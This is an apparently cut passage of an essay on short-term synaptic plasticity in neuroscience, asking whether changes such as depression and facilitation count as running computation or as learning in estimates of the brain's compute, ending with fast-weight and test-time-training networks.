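A cortical neuron receives input from thousands of others, some firing less than once per second and some more than 200 times. If every spike had the same effect, the fastest inputs would drown out changes in the slow ones. Abbott, Varela and colleagues (1997) proposed in *Synaptic depression and cortical gain control* that depression prevents this. They measured depression in slices of rat visual cortex and built a model from the measurements. In the model, equal percentage changes in the firing rates of slow and fast inputs produced equal responses in the receiving neuron.

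The mechanism follows from the depletion formula, in which the total release per second levels off at about 1/τ at high firing rates, where τ is the recovery time. If the rate ν suddenly rises by Δν, the supply takes time to adjust. Each spike still releases about 1/(ντ), so for a moment the release per second is

(ν + Δν) / (ντ) = (1/τ)(1 + Δν/ν)

The jump depends on Δν/ν, the proportional change in the rate. The table shows the jump, calculated from the full formula, for two inputs whose rates each rise by 50%, with p = 0.5 and τ = 1 second. Release is in multiples of the full supply.

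| Release per second | Input rising from 10 to 15 spikes per second | Input rising from 100 to 150 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Just after the change | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| After the supply has adjusted | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Size of the jump | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Size of the jump without depression | 2.5 | 25 |

Depression makes the effects of the two inputs nearly equal, whereas without it the faster input would have ten times the effect of the slower one. Each synapse adjusts for its own input, while inhibition of the whole neuron would weaken its response to everything. The drawback is that the receiving neuron responds in almost the same way to a steady 100 spikes per second as to a steady 150.

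Abbott and Regehr (2004), in *Synaptic computation*, suggest that birds use the same effect to locate sounds. Certain neurons in the brainstem compare when a sound reaches each ear. A louder sound makes their inputs fire faster, which could disrupt the comparison, but depression keeps the total input about the same.

Gain control works only within a range of firing rates. *Exploring the Relationship Between Synaptic Dynamics Properties* (Beltran-Velandia, Scherf and Bogdan, 2026) simulated a neuron with 200 depressing inputs. Half fired at 10 spikes per second, while the rate of the other half rose and fell by 50% around a faster baseline. One type of synapse was modelled on the response curve from the 1997 study. With these synapses and a baseline of 100 spikes per second, the rise and fall changed the neuron's voltage by 0.85 millivolts, barely above the random fluctuations of 0.78. At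 300, this signal was only 0.48 millivolts, below the fluctuations of 0.71, and the neuron lost the pattern. A second type of synapse, which depressed less steeply as the rate rose, preserved the pattern even at 500.

The approximation also needs a firing rate well above 1/(pτ), which is two spikes per second for the synapse in the table. Carlsmith estimates that the average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times per second, so this kind of gain control would matter mainly for inputs that fire fast or in bursts.

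### Filtering and adaptation

A synapse can also transmit some patterns of spikes better than others. Abbott and Regehr compare how different synapses respond to the same irregular train of spikes, averaging 20 per second. The climbing fibre, one of the inputs to the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, has a high release probability. Depression dominates at its synapses, so they transmit best after a pause and act as low-pass filters, favouring slow trains. Parallel fibres, which contact the same Purkinje cells, have a low release probability and facilitate, so they favour fast trains. A hippocampal synapse with an intermediate release probability responds best to rates in between.

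Two model synapses in the same review each receive 35 spikes per second and transmit about a quarter of them, but they transmit different ones. The depressing synapse tends to respond after a lull and the facilitating one during a burst. If a neuron's axon forms both kinds of synapse, its targets receive different signals from the same spikes, and a recording of the neuron's firing would not show the difference.

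Filtering can pick out spikes that carry useful information. Neurons in the hippocampus fire bursts when an animal is in a particular place. Kandaswamy, Deng and colleagues (2010), in *The role of presynaptic dynamics in processing of natural spike trains*, describe short-term plasticity at hippocampal synapses as a filter that lets these bursts through and amplifies them. However, *Short-term synaptic plasticity as a temporal filter* points out that when a synapse filters by depression, constant fast input can weaken it so much that it no longer transmits the slow signals it is supposed to favour.

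Depression may also explain why many sensory neurons respond strongly to something new and then stop responding if it continues. The best evidence in Abbott and Regehr's review comes from recordings inside cortical neurons of living rats. When experimenters moved a whisker four times per second, the recorded neuron fired only during the first second. Its voltage response to each movement shrank until it no longer reached the threshold for a spike. Extensive tests traced the decline to depression at the synapses that bring signals from the thalamus to the cortex.

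This kind of adaptation is one of the clearest cases for counting short-term plasticity as part of the running computation. The synapses reduce the neuron's response while the stimulus is still present, and a model with fixed synapses would have to produce the same decline in some other way. The recordings show how a neuron responded, but not what the rat perceived.

### Telling time without a clock

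Buonomano and Maass, in *State-dependent Computations*, describe short-term plasticity as a "hidden" part of a network's internal state, because a network can be silent while its synapses still differ from their resting condition. Motanis, Seay and Buonomano, in *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity as a Mechanism for Sensory Timing*, think short-term plasticity could let the brain measure short intervals, because the changes last tens to hundreds of milliseconds, as do many of the intervals that matter in hearing and communication.

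In *Timing in the Absence of Clocks*, Karmarkar and Buonomano (2007) simulated how this could work with 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons. A first tone makes some of the neurons fire and changes the synapses. If an identical tone follows 100 milliseconds later, the synapses have only partly recovered, so a somewhat different set of neurons fires. After 200 milliseconds they have recovered further, and the set is different again. Output neurons can learn to recognise each set, and so signal how long the interval was. Karmarkar and Buonomano described the network's state with 12,700 numbers, one for each of the 500 neurons and 12,200 synapses, so more than 95% of the numbers described synapses. Abbott and Regehr make the same point about real circuits, which also have far more synapses than neurons.

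A network like this cannot reset itself on demand. If an extra tone comes at an unpredictable moment before the interval, the synapses start from a different state each time, so the interval should become harder to judge. A mental stopwatch should be less affected, since a person could restart it or subtract one reading from another.

Karmarkar and Buonomano tested this by asking people to judge the interval between the last two tones they heard. For intervals around 100 milliseconds, people could normally detect a difference of about 20 milliseconds. When an extra tone came first at an unpredictable time, they needed a difference of 46 milliseconds. An extra tone at a predictable time did not have this effect. The effect was also absent for an unpredictable tone when the interval was around a second, which is longer than the few hundred milliseconds the network needs to return to rest.

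The results are hard to explain with a simple stopwatch model, but they don't show that synaptic changes are the cause. Slow inhibition also helped to make the simulated network's state depend on time, and any other process that takes a few hundred milliseconds to fade could produce the same errors.

### Slices and living animals

Most of the evidence for these computations comes from brain slices and models. Slices show that synapses have the necessary properties, and models show that a network could use them. In 1997, O'Donovan and Rinzel asked whether active networks actually do use them. They wrote that finding out would require altering depression within a working network and measuring how its output changed, which they expected to be difficult. The whisker recordings provide partial evidence, because they link depression to a neuron's response in a living animal. The timing experiment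 measured behaviour but did not observe synapses. Shin and colleagues altered synapses and measured behaviour, but the memory they tested lasted for days, and their method affected more than facilitation.

Results from slices can also be misleading. The calyx of Held is a very large synapse in the part of the brainstem that locates sounds. In slices it depresses strongly at high rates, but recordings from living animals showed no evidence that depression affected its responses. Researchers reproduced this result in slices by lowering the calcium in the surrounding fluid, which reduces the release probability. Many slice experiments use more calcium than the living brain contains, so they may exaggerate both depression and the case for gain control.

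### Where Pearlmutter put the cost

While preparing his estimate, Carlsmith interviewed Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* (2019) summarises the discussion. Carlsmith asked whether one FLOP was enough to model a spike through a synapse. Pearlmutter replied that deep neural networks use one, but that in the brain the probability of neurotransmitter release depends on recent spiking at the synapse. He wasn't sure how many FLOPs this would add, but thought it might not be many because a synapse probably stores very little state.

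Pearlmutter discussed learning separately, and his best guess was that it would double the total, by analogy with the algorithms that train artificial networks. So he raised release history as part of the computation needed for a spike through a synapse, while Carlsmith's report put short-term plasticity under learning.

Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, did much the same. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* (2020) lists recent spiking among several factors that might raise the compute needed for a spike through a synapse above one FLOP. He thought a synapse might have dozens of possible states. Six bits are enough to distinguish 64 states, which fits Pearlmutter's remark about how little a synapse stores. Marblestone's best guess was 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, while Pearlmutter thought 1 to 100 low-precision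 FLOPs sounded about right. An allowance of 15 to 35 FLOPs for short-term plasticity falls within both ranges.

The conversations are weak evidence about how to classify short-term plasticity. Carlsmith didn't ask either man whether it is learning, and both mentioned recent spiking in answer to a question about what happens when a spike arrives. But the conversations show that people who think about how much computation it takes to run a brain can come to consider a synapse's release history without thinking about learning.

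### When the state has content

The comparison with voltage is most convincing when a synapse responds only to its own recent input, but some short-lived changes depend on both neurons. Abbott and Regehr describe how a receiving neuron can release endocannabinoids, chemicals that travel back across the synapse and reduce transmitter release for tens of seconds. They thought this might happen selectively at synapses where both neurons had been active, though nobody had tested it. Such a change would record which neurons fired together and so could store a particular association, which looks much more like learning than a drop in the transmitter supply does.

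One reply is that a change can store content without being learning, since any system with memory stores content in its state. A pocket calculator keeps the first number while its user types the second, but it has not learned that number. In Karmarkar and Buonomano's network, the synapses hold specific information about when the last tone came, although they change only in response to the sending neuron.

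The model in *Plasticity-induced multistability on fast and slow timescales enables optimal information encoding* shows how far this reply can go. A single variable γ sets the strength of the connections between an excitatory and an inhibitory population, whose activities are x_E and x_I:

τp dγ/dt = −γ + p x_E x_I

Here p is the strength of the plasticity. The first term on the right makes γ decay like a state variable, and the second is a Hebbian product of presynaptic and postsynaptic activity. If τp is long, γ slowly adjusts the network so that its activity carries more information about the input, while a short τp lets the network distinguish the order of its inputs. The same rule can look like learning or like running computation, depending on how fast it acts. But the model uses one γ for all connections, so it cannot store an association between particular neurons.

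The reply also raises a problem, because a memory that lasts for years is stored in the physical state of the brain too. Someone who treats all stored content as state therefore needs another reason to count long-term plasticity as learning. The lack of an error signal or reward in short-term changes can't distinguish them from long-term ones, because the simplest Hebbian rule for long-term change uses neither. The remaining difference is that short-term changes act quickly and then fade.

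The effects of a short-term change at a synapse can outlast the change itself, because it can alter the firing of other neurons, and that firing can cause lasting changes elsewhere. This may have happened in Shin and colleagues' control rats, which still remembered the tone a day after any facilitation during training had faded.

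## The view that these changes are learning

A guest who memorises a hotel room number and forgets it a week after checking out has still learned it. We ordinarily call a change learning because of what caused it and what it is good for, even if it doesn't last. It is hard to say why learning should include changes that last a week but exclude those that last five seconds.

Carlsmith defines learning in much the same way, as the changes by which experience shapes the brain's signaling so that the brain performs tasks better and stores information relevant to them. This definition sets no minimum duration, and facilitation and depression can satisfy it. Spikes cause them, they alter the response to later spikes, and in Natschläger and colleagues' network they were the only memory available for the task. If altered synapses hold the phone number while someone walks to the telephone, they store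 the information that the task requires.

Facilitation at the same synapse can be a change of parameter or a change of state, depending on the model. If a modeller describes the synapse by a single weight, the weight is a parameter and facilitation changes it. In the Tsodyks–Markram equations, facilitation is a change of state. Someone who prefers the comparison with membrane voltage will answer that u and x are state variables and that learning changes parameters, but this answer depends on using the Tsodyks–Markram equations.

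### Carlsmith's classification

Carlsmith lists short-term plasticity under learning, alongside long-term plasticity. The list also includes changes in how plastic a synapse is, changes in a neuron's own electrical properties (such as its firing threshold), and the growth and loss of neurons, synapses and dendritic spines, the small protrusions where a neuron receives many of its excitatory inputs.

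He adds that some learning may need none of these. A pattern of firing in a network with fixed synapses might store a short-term memory, and he leaves this out of the learning budget only because the signaling budget already covers it. By his definition, a person who keeps a phone number in mind through continued firing is also learning it. In practice, his learning budget contains everything that his basic model of signaling omits. That model gives each synapse a fixed weight, so he counts short-term plasticity as learning.

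Carlsmith observes that tying one's shoes takes little learning once one knows how, and he does not require the slower mechanisms on the list for brief tasks. By the figures he cites, an adult human gains at most a few hundred new neurons a day, and adult mice formed and lost only 3–5% of their dendritic spines in two weeks. Even the gene activity that biologists call rapid takes minutes. These changes are too slow to affect a phone call that begins five seconds from now. But in a note to the same passage, he concedes that short-term plasticity is fairly fast and may be involved in working memory, which many tasks require.

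Carlsmith exempts slow mechanisms, and short-term plasticity is the item on his learning list that least qualifies. This is a tension rather than a contradiction, because he exempts nothing for his main question. Learning a new task is one of the things the brain can do, so a budget for everything it can do has to include every form of learning. The problem arises if a reader relies on his headings. By analogy with a trained artificial network, they might take the signaling budget as the compute needed to run a brain that already knows its job. That budget would then leave out a mechanism that the job may need within its first second. The heading "learning" explains why the basic model lacks the mechanism, but it doesn't show which tasks can do without it.

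### Short-lived changes that depend on both neurons

The case for learning is stronger when a short-lived change links two particular neurons. Abbott and Regehr could only speculate that endocannabinoids might produce such changes. In *Mechanical actions of dendritic-spine enlargement on presynaptic exocytosis*, Ucar, Watanabe and colleagues (2021) found a different mechanism by experiment. Spines often enlarge during learning, and they are tightly attached to the presynaptic terminals opposite them, so an enlarging spine might press on the terminal and change how it works.

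To find out, they pushed presynaptic terminals gently and briefly with a glass pipette in cultured slices of rat brain. The terminals then released markedly more glutamate when stimulated. They also contained more assembled SNARE proteins, which fuse vesicles with the membrane. Both effects lasted more than 20 minutes. Unlike facilitation, the change in the SNARE proteins did not depend on the calcium concentration in the terminal.

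The pipette had stood in for a spine, so the team next made real spines grow by freeing glutamate beside them with a laser. The terminals released more transmitter only when the spine lengthened and pushed against them. The direction of growth should not have mattered if the cause were a chemical messenger from the enlarged spine, so pressure is more likely.

*Reshaping Neural Representation via Associative, Presynaptic Short-Term Plasticity*, which builds a theory on this finding, calls the plasticity associative because it requires activity in both neurons at once. The experiment is direct evidence only that an enlarged spine strengthens release. Glutamate freed by a laser replaced the sending neuron's signal, so the claim that the change is associative depends on what makes spines enlarge in a living brain. The effect also lasts more than 20 minutes, which is long for something called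 "short-term". Carlsmith, who puts the boundary at a few seconds, would call it long-term.

The theory asks how synapses should change if the aim is for a network's spikes to carry as much information as possible about a stimulus. The measure is Fisher information, which indicates how precisely an observer could estimate some feature of the stimulus from the spikes. Each synapse follows the Tsodyks–Markram model with facilitation left out, so that u always equals U. The learning rule can adjust two things, the fixed weight w and the release parameter U. When connections are weak, the best adjustment for either one, written Z, has a Hebbian form:

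ΔZ ∝ ∫ (postsynaptic factor) × (smoothed presynaptic factor) dt

The postsynaptic factor is the receiving neuron's firing rate, weighted by how much its input reveals about the stimulus. The presynaptic factor is the sending neuron's firing rate multiplied by a sensitivity f, which measures how much a small increase in w or U would raise the synapse's output at that moment. In a rested synapse, f is 1 for both. If the sending neuron keeps firing at a steady rate ν, and the supply recovers with time constant τ, the sensitivities settle at

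f for w = 1 / (1 + Uντ)

f for U = 1 / (1 + Uντ)²

With U = 0.15, τ = 0.5 seconds and 10 spikes per second, these come to 0.57 and 0.33. Increasing U has less effect during steady firing because each spike that releases more transmitter leaves less for the next. The sensitivity to U can become negative on the way to the steady value. The rule therefore gives most weight to the moment when the sending neuron starts to fire.

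When neurons fire one after another, this rule makes the strongest connections run backwards, from later neurons to earlier ones, whereas the classic rules based on spike timing make the forward connections stronger. If neuron A starts firing first and B joins in while A is still active, the rule strengthens the synapse from B to A, because A is already firing when B starts. The synapse from A to B gains less, because B is still silent when A starts.

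The theory's simulations used a ring of 64 neurons and a stimulus that travelled around it once per second. Training increased the Fisher information most when it could adjust both w and U, less when it could adjust only w in depressing synapses, and least with ordinary fixed-strength synapses. When the stimulus was gone and only a weak background input remained, the network with both adjusted produced bursts of firing that ran around the ring in reverse. The hippocampus does something similar when it replays a recent route backwards. The network with fixed U also produced reverse replay, but less reliably and only with three times the background input. The network with fixed-strength synapses replayed the sequence forwards.

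These results show how a brain might benefit from adjusting release probability according to the activity of both neurons. They offer little evidence about fading, because U keeps its trained value in the model. A supporter of the running-computation view can also easily accept them, since that view already counts a change in a parameter such as U as learning.

### Recovering a memory that the network would lose

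Fading is part of the model that Del Gaudio, Ghimenti and Ganguli (2025) present in *Short-term plasticity recalls forgotten memories through a trampoline mechanism*. They start from a Hopfield network, which stores patterns of activity in its weights and can complete a pattern from a rough version of it. Each connection has a permanent part J, which holds the stored patterns, and a temporary part A:

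Wᵢⱼ(t) = Jᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ(t)

p dAᵢⱼ/dt = −Aᵢⱼ + (k/N) yᵢ yⱼ

Here y is a neuron's activity, N is the number of neurons, k is the strength of the short-term plasticity and p is its time constant. The second equation has the same form as the rule for γ in the previous section, where all the connections shared a single variable. Here each pair of neurons has its own A, so the temporary part can record which neurons were active together.

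A Hopfield network that stores too many patterns for its size can no longer settle on any of them, because the patterns interfere. Even if it starts close to a stored pattern, it often moves closer for a while, then drifts off to a state that resembles none of them. Del Gaudio and colleagues found that short-term plasticity can keep the network near the right pattern. While the network is close, the plasticity strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together, which makes the current state more stable. They compare this to a heavy ball on a trampoline, whose weight deepens the hollow it is sitting in. If the plasticity is strong enough, the network stays close to the memory permanently.

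The benefit depends on timing. For a given k, the best value of p is matched to how long the network stays near the pattern. Short-term plasticity barely raised the capacity calculated from the network's resting states, but it greatly changed the path the network took.

A counts as learning by Carlsmith's definition, because recent activity changes specific connections and the change improves performance on a task. But the memory was in J from the beginning, and A only helped the network reach it. Once the network has settled, each A stays at (k/N)yᵢyⱼ only while the neurons remain active. If they fell silent, A would fade with time constant p. One could equally call A part of remembering. The definition fits more clearly when fast Hebbian changes store something new, as in some models of working memory.

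### One event, a lasting response

Some learning is nearly as quick as facilitation but doesn't fade the way facilitation does. The best-known example comes from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place, called the cell's place field. A neuron can acquire a place field from a single event through behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity, which Bittner and colleagues described in 2017.

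The event is a plateau potential, a large and prolonged rise in the voltage of the receiving neuron. In the living brain, input from the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, drives it. Experimenters can also cause one by injecting a strong current into the cell while a mouse runs on a treadmill. According to *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis*, one plateau is enough to give the neuron a place field at a location the mouse passes within a few seconds before or after the plateau. A second plateau at a nearby location moves the field there. If the second location is far enough away, the neuron keeps the first field and gains another.

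Cone and Shouval (2021) point out in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* that older rules of plasticity require the two neurons to be active within tens of milliseconds of each other. The window here is roughly a hundred times wider. It can last up to several seconds, according to *A realistic computational model for the formation of a Place Cell*, and the effect is greatest when input and plateau coincide. A mouse running at 20 centimetres per second covers 60 centimetres in three seconds, so one plateau can strengthen synapses that were active at different points along that distance.

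A plateau potential on its own leaves the synapses unchanged. *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* (2023) explains that the plateau strengthens inputs that arrive with it or several hundred milliseconds earlier, even if they were too weak to make the neuron fire. It adds that researchers have reproduced the effect in brain slices. According to *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity* (2025), the effect depends on when the input arrives relative to the plateau, not on the relative timing of spikes in the two neurons. The process is therefore associative but not Hebbian in the usual sense.

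Plateau potentials can also weaken synapses. In *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (2021), plateaus close to an existing place field caused less strengthening and more weakening than plateaus further away. Experiments and modelling traced this to the current strength of each synapse. Weak inputs grew stronger, while strong inputs grew weaker. This helps to explain how a second plateau can move a place field, because the inputs that supported the old location are already strong and so weaken, while those at the new location strengthen.

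On the running-computation view, the one remaining difference between short-term plasticity and learning is that short-term changes act quickly and then fade. But behavioral timescale plasticity can also be started by a single event lasting seconds during ongoing behaviour, and the resulting place field remains when the event is over. Speed alone therefore can't make a change part of the running computation, so only fading can still separate short-term plasticity from learning.

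It also complicates Carlsmith's exemption for brief tasks. Whether a mechanism can affect a task depends on how soon it takes effect, not on how long it lasts. A mouse that runs the same track for several minutes could use a place field it acquired near the start. An estimate for those minutes can leave out the growth of new neurons, but it can't leave out long-term plasticity merely because the changes are long-term.

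### Does facilitation deserve the name?

Learning can be quick, but not every quick change in a synapse is learning. Ordinary facilitation and depression depend only on the sending neuron. A burst travelling down an axon changes the synapses along it regardless of what the receiving neurons are doing. The change records that the sending neuron fired recently. That may be enough to hold an item in working memory, but it doesn't connect the neuron's activity with anything else.

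This alone doesn't rule out learning. Psychologists count habituation as a simple form of learning, even though it involves no pairing of events. In habituation, an animal gradually stops responding to a harmless repeated stimulus. But psychologists usually distinguish habituation from sensory adaptation, which is closer to what happened when the rat's neuron stopped firing in response to the repeated whisker movements.

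The greater problem is that a definition loose enough to include facilitation includes almost everything. Changes in a neuron's membrane voltage would qualify, since the brain could perform few tasks without them, and so would dark adaptation in the eye. If all of this is learning, running computation includes only what a neuron could do with no trace of the past. Carlsmith avoids this result by assigning anything he has already counted to the signaling budget, but that is an accounting rule, not part of his definition. The definition fits changes such as those reported by Ucar and colleagues much better than it fits facilitation, because those changes can alter one connection according to what happened on both sides of it.

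### Starting and gating lasting changes

Defenders of the learning view also reply that facilitation and depression, before they fade, may help determine which lasting changes occur. If so, they would be the first stage of learning even when they store nothing lasting themselves.

Padamsey, Tong and Emptage (2017) provide evidence for such a gate in *Glutamate is required for depression but not potentiation of long-term presynaptic function*. They found that pairing spikes in the sending and receiving neurons caused a lasting increase in release probability at synapses in the rodent hippocampus, even with no glutamate signalling between the neurons. The receiving neuron triggers this increase through nitric oxide, which travels back across the synapse. Glutamate released from the sending neuron's terminal acts on receptors on that same terminal and lowers the release probability. The lasting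 change depends on the balance between these two effects.

Short-term plasticity affects that balance because it alters the chance that a spike releases glutamate. Depression makes release fail more often, which should favour lasting strengthening, while facilitation makes failures rarer and so should favour lasting weakening. If this inference is right, a brief change in a synapse's strength can promote a lasting change in the opposite direction. Facilitation would then be unlikely to be the first stage of long-term strengthening, at least at these synapses, though it would still influence learning there.

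A more familiar idea is that brief synaptic strengthening helps bring about lasting strengthening, and a recent study of human memory draws on it. In *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory*, Pougeon, Belletier and colleagues (2026) asked students to remember a series of letters. After each letter, the students spent six seconds judging whether digits were odd or even, as fast as they could. They recalled about one letter when the digit task took priority, compared with an average of 5.8 when they had only the letters to remember.

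Pougeon and colleagues wanted to know where that one letter came from. In half of the trials, the students counted backwards for a minute before recall, which should have erased anything held only in working memory. They still recalled 0.48 letters, compared with 1.05 without the delay. In a second experiment, other students also repeated nonsense syllables aloud during the task, to stop them rehearsing the letters. The delay reduced their recall from 0.95 to 0.62 letters. Recall after the delay was therefore roughly half to two-thirds of recall without it, and the researchers attribute what was left to long-term memory.

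The students in the first experiment forgot about 85% of the letters within about 40 seconds, and the rest much more slowly. Pougeon and colleagues think this pattern fits a temporary store in synapses, which fades unless something reactivates it. Drawing on earlier work, they add that short-term plasticity might also supply building blocks for the lasting changes behind long-term memory. But their experiments measured recall, so they can't show that the short-term changes led to the lasting ones. The lasting trace might have formed separately while the temporary one was fading. Shin and colleagues' experiment with knockdown rats provides more direct evidence, though it isn't conclusive.

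Even a proven link would not be enough to classify facilitation as learning, because a process can contribute to learning while its ordinary function is something else. Spikes also start lasting changes in synapses, but Carlsmith still counts them as signaling.

The proposed eligibility trace is the best example of a short-lived process that belongs under learning, because it has no other function. Cone and Shouval propose that an input leaves this temporary mark at the synapse, which would explain how a plateau potential can strengthen an input that arrived seconds earlier. There is one kind of trace for strengthening and another for weakening. Both last on the order of seconds, and a plateau potential converts them into a change in synaptic strength. The biological basis of the traces remains unclear. If they exist, many must fade before a plateau potential occurs, and the brain has to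 maintain those too. Facilitation alters the signals passing through a synapse whether or not any lasting change follows, but a trace that fades unused does not affect them.

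## The view that there is no natural dividing line

On a third view, the brain has no line between running computation and learning, whereas the other two views place facilitation on one side or the other. Synaptic changes last anywhere from milliseconds to years, and the quick and slow ones affect one another. On this view, the separate budgets for running computation and learning reflect how people study brains and build computers.

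### Marder's wall

Eve Marder of Brandeis University studies a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and related animals. She told Carlsmith that experimenters and theorists sometimes act as though short-term, middle-term and long-term changes in the nervous system were sharply separate, according to Open Philanthropy's summary, *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020).

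She thought the reasons were partly practical. An experiment has to fit into some period, such as two hours or two weeks, so researchers design it to show what differs over that period, but the underlying processes need not have time constants of that length. Modellers also used to lack the computing power to follow fast processes over long times. They therefore separated the timescales, whether or not this suited the biology, and the separation became an ingrained belief.

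In Marder's view, slow processes keep changing the conditions under which fast ones operate. She granted that a modeller can hold the slow variables fixed and compute only the fast ones if the network is stationary over the chosen window, but she thought it never really is. For a task as short as the phone call, this worry hardly applies to the slowest processes, because one with a time constant of an hour completes only 0.14% of its course in five seconds. A process with a time constant of ten seconds completes 39%, so it can't be treated as either fixed or finished. Augmentation has a time constant in roughly this range, so the separation between fast and slow variables is least convincing at the timescale of the phone call.

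### A chain from seconds to years

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, asked how a synapse can take in new memories quickly without losing old ones. Their model replaces the single weight with a chain of variables, which they compare to the levels of liquid in a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker, u₁, is the strength of the synapse. An event that strengthens the synapse pours liquid into this beaker, and an event that weakens it takes liquid out. The liquid then flows through the tubes, in whichever direction evens out the levels. If beaker k has area Cₖ and the tube to the next beaker has width gₖ, then

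Cₖ duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) − gₖ(uₖ − uₖ₊₁)

In the version that works best, each beaker has twice the area of the one before, and each tube is half as wide as the one before. The timescale of a variable, roughly Cₖ/gₖ, therefore quadruples at every step. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is one second, as in some of Benna and Fusi's simulations, twelve variables cover timescales from seconds to more than a year.

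| Variable | Area of beaker, relative to the first | Width of outgoing tube, relative to the first | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 8 seconds |
| 3rd | 4 | 1/4 | 2 minutes |
| 5th | 16 | 1/16 | 34 minutes |
| 7th | 64 | 1/64 | 9 hours |
| 9th | 256 | 1/256 | 6 days |
| 12th | 2,048 | 1/2,048 | Just over a year |

These proportions also determine how a memory fades. The first k beakers have a combined area about 2ᵏ times that of the first, so once the added liquid has spread evenly over them, the level is down to about 1/2ᵏ of where it began. Each further beaker halves the level again and takes four times as long to fill as the one before, so the level falls with time t as 1/√t.

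Suppose we divide this chain by timescale, counting the fast end as running computation and the slow end as learning. Carlsmith's boundary of a few seconds comes before the first beaker, so the whole chain counts as learning. A boundary at five minutes falls after the third beaker, and one at three hours, when long-term potentiation starts to need new protein, falls between the sixth and the seventh. All the variables follow the same kind of equation, which gives no reason to divide the chain at one tube rather than another.

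The slow variables also affect the fast ones. In one simulation, a synapse went through five strengthening events and then one weakening event, and the weakening lasted. Another went through fifty strengthening events and then two weakening events. The two synapses were then about equally strong, but the second one's weakening soon wore off because liquid flowed back from the slower beakers.

This two-way flow accounts for much of the model's performance. With it, the time for which a memory stays detectable grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, N. If the fast and slow variables do not interact, that time grows at best with √N, and the initial trace is also weaker. Benna and Fusi's figure for the human brain is 10¹⁴ synapses, which makes √N ten million, so separating the model's fast and slow variables could shorten the life of a memory by a factor approaching ten million.

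However, theorists designed the chain for efficient storage and judged it by how well an ideal observer could detect random, unrelated memories. They assumed that synapses have an even spread of timescales, which nobody has measured. More importantly, liquid enters the chain only when the conditions for potentiation or long-term depression are met, and the model omits leftover calcium and missing vesicles. The model makes any cut within long-term plasticity look arbitrary, but there could still be a natural cut between long-term plasticity and facilitation.

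Engineers have used the chain in artificial systems. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) used it to reduce forgetting in agents that learn by trial and error. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a two-variable version as a memory for language models. The link between two items that occur together only once should soon fade. If they keep occurring together, the slow variable should rise until it sustains the fast one, and the link should then last without moving to another store.

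The extra variables need not take much arithmetic. Carlsmith notes that the 2018 agents had 30 extra variables per connection but took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. He estimates 2 to 30 times the FLOPs of a model with one number per synapse, and calls the range very uncertain. Each variable changes four times more slowly than the one before it, so a program could in principle update it a quarter as often. The whole chain would then need only about a third more arithmetic than its first variable, so moving the line between computation and learning from one slow variable to another would hardly change the amount of arithmetic counted as computation.

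### One variable, two uses

Ahokainen and Linne (2026), in *A unified model of short- and long-term plasticity*, supply the connection to facilitation and depression that the chain lacks. Their synapse follows the Tsodyks–Markram equations, and each presynaptic spike adds the released amount, u × x, to a further variable y, which decays within tens of milliseconds. When the receiving neuron fires, the lasting weight w grows by

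Δw ∝ y z

where z is a trace of the receiving neuron's own earlier spikes. The same y also sets the current that flows into the receiving neuron. A program calculates y once and uses it both to run the network and to train it.

Short-term plasticity thereby influences which synapses grow stronger in the long term. A depressing synapse has little transmitter left to release when the sending neuron fires fast, so it strengthens most at moderate firing rates, while a facilitating synapse strengthens most at higher rates. Ahokainen and Linne let simulated networks organise themselves under this rule, then tested how much information the networks retained and transformed. These networks did better on most tasks than networks in which the two kinds of plasticity were not coupled.

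The model fits recordings from the rat visual cortex, but Ahokainen and Linne also fitted an uncoupled rule to the same recordings, so the fit is weak evidence that real synapses are coupled. They cite more direct evidence from Froemke and colleagues, who found that short-term depression affected lasting changes in slices of visual cortex. Lasting changes can also affect short-term plasticity, as the apparent rise in U after long-term potentiation suggests. *Pre- and postsynaptically expressed spike-timing-dependent plasticity contribute differentially to neuronal learning* models one kind of lasting change as such a shift in baseline release probability. According to *Short-term depression and long-term plasticity together tune sensitive range of synaptic plasticity*, few studies have examined how the two kinds of plasticity interact during activity.

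Two processes can interact and still be distinct, although it may then be unclear how much of their combined effect to attribute to each. In Ahokainen and Linne's equations, u, x and y all return to rest when the spikes stop, while w keeps its value. The case against a dividing line is stronger for the arithmetic, which can serve computation and learning at once, than for the variables.

### Networks that rewrite their weights while running

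Some artificial networks change their weights as they process inputs, although such networks are supposed to be the clear case of learning kept separate from computation, with weights that stay fixed after training. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) traces these exceptions to 1981, when Christoph von der Malsburg proposed multiplying ordinary slow weights by fast ones that depend on the context. In 1987 Hinton and Plaut added together two sets of weights that learned at different speeds. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network by gradient descent to change the weights of another as inputs arrived. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, interpret such fast weights as a short-term memory held in synapses.

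Test-time training goes further, because the network continues to learn by gradient descent after its developers have finished training it. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the simplest form of the method, the network predicts each token from the one before, measures its error ℓₜ and adjusts its fast weights W:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

The gradient ∇ℓₜ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the network takes a small step in the opposite direction. Its developers originally trained it with the same kind of step.

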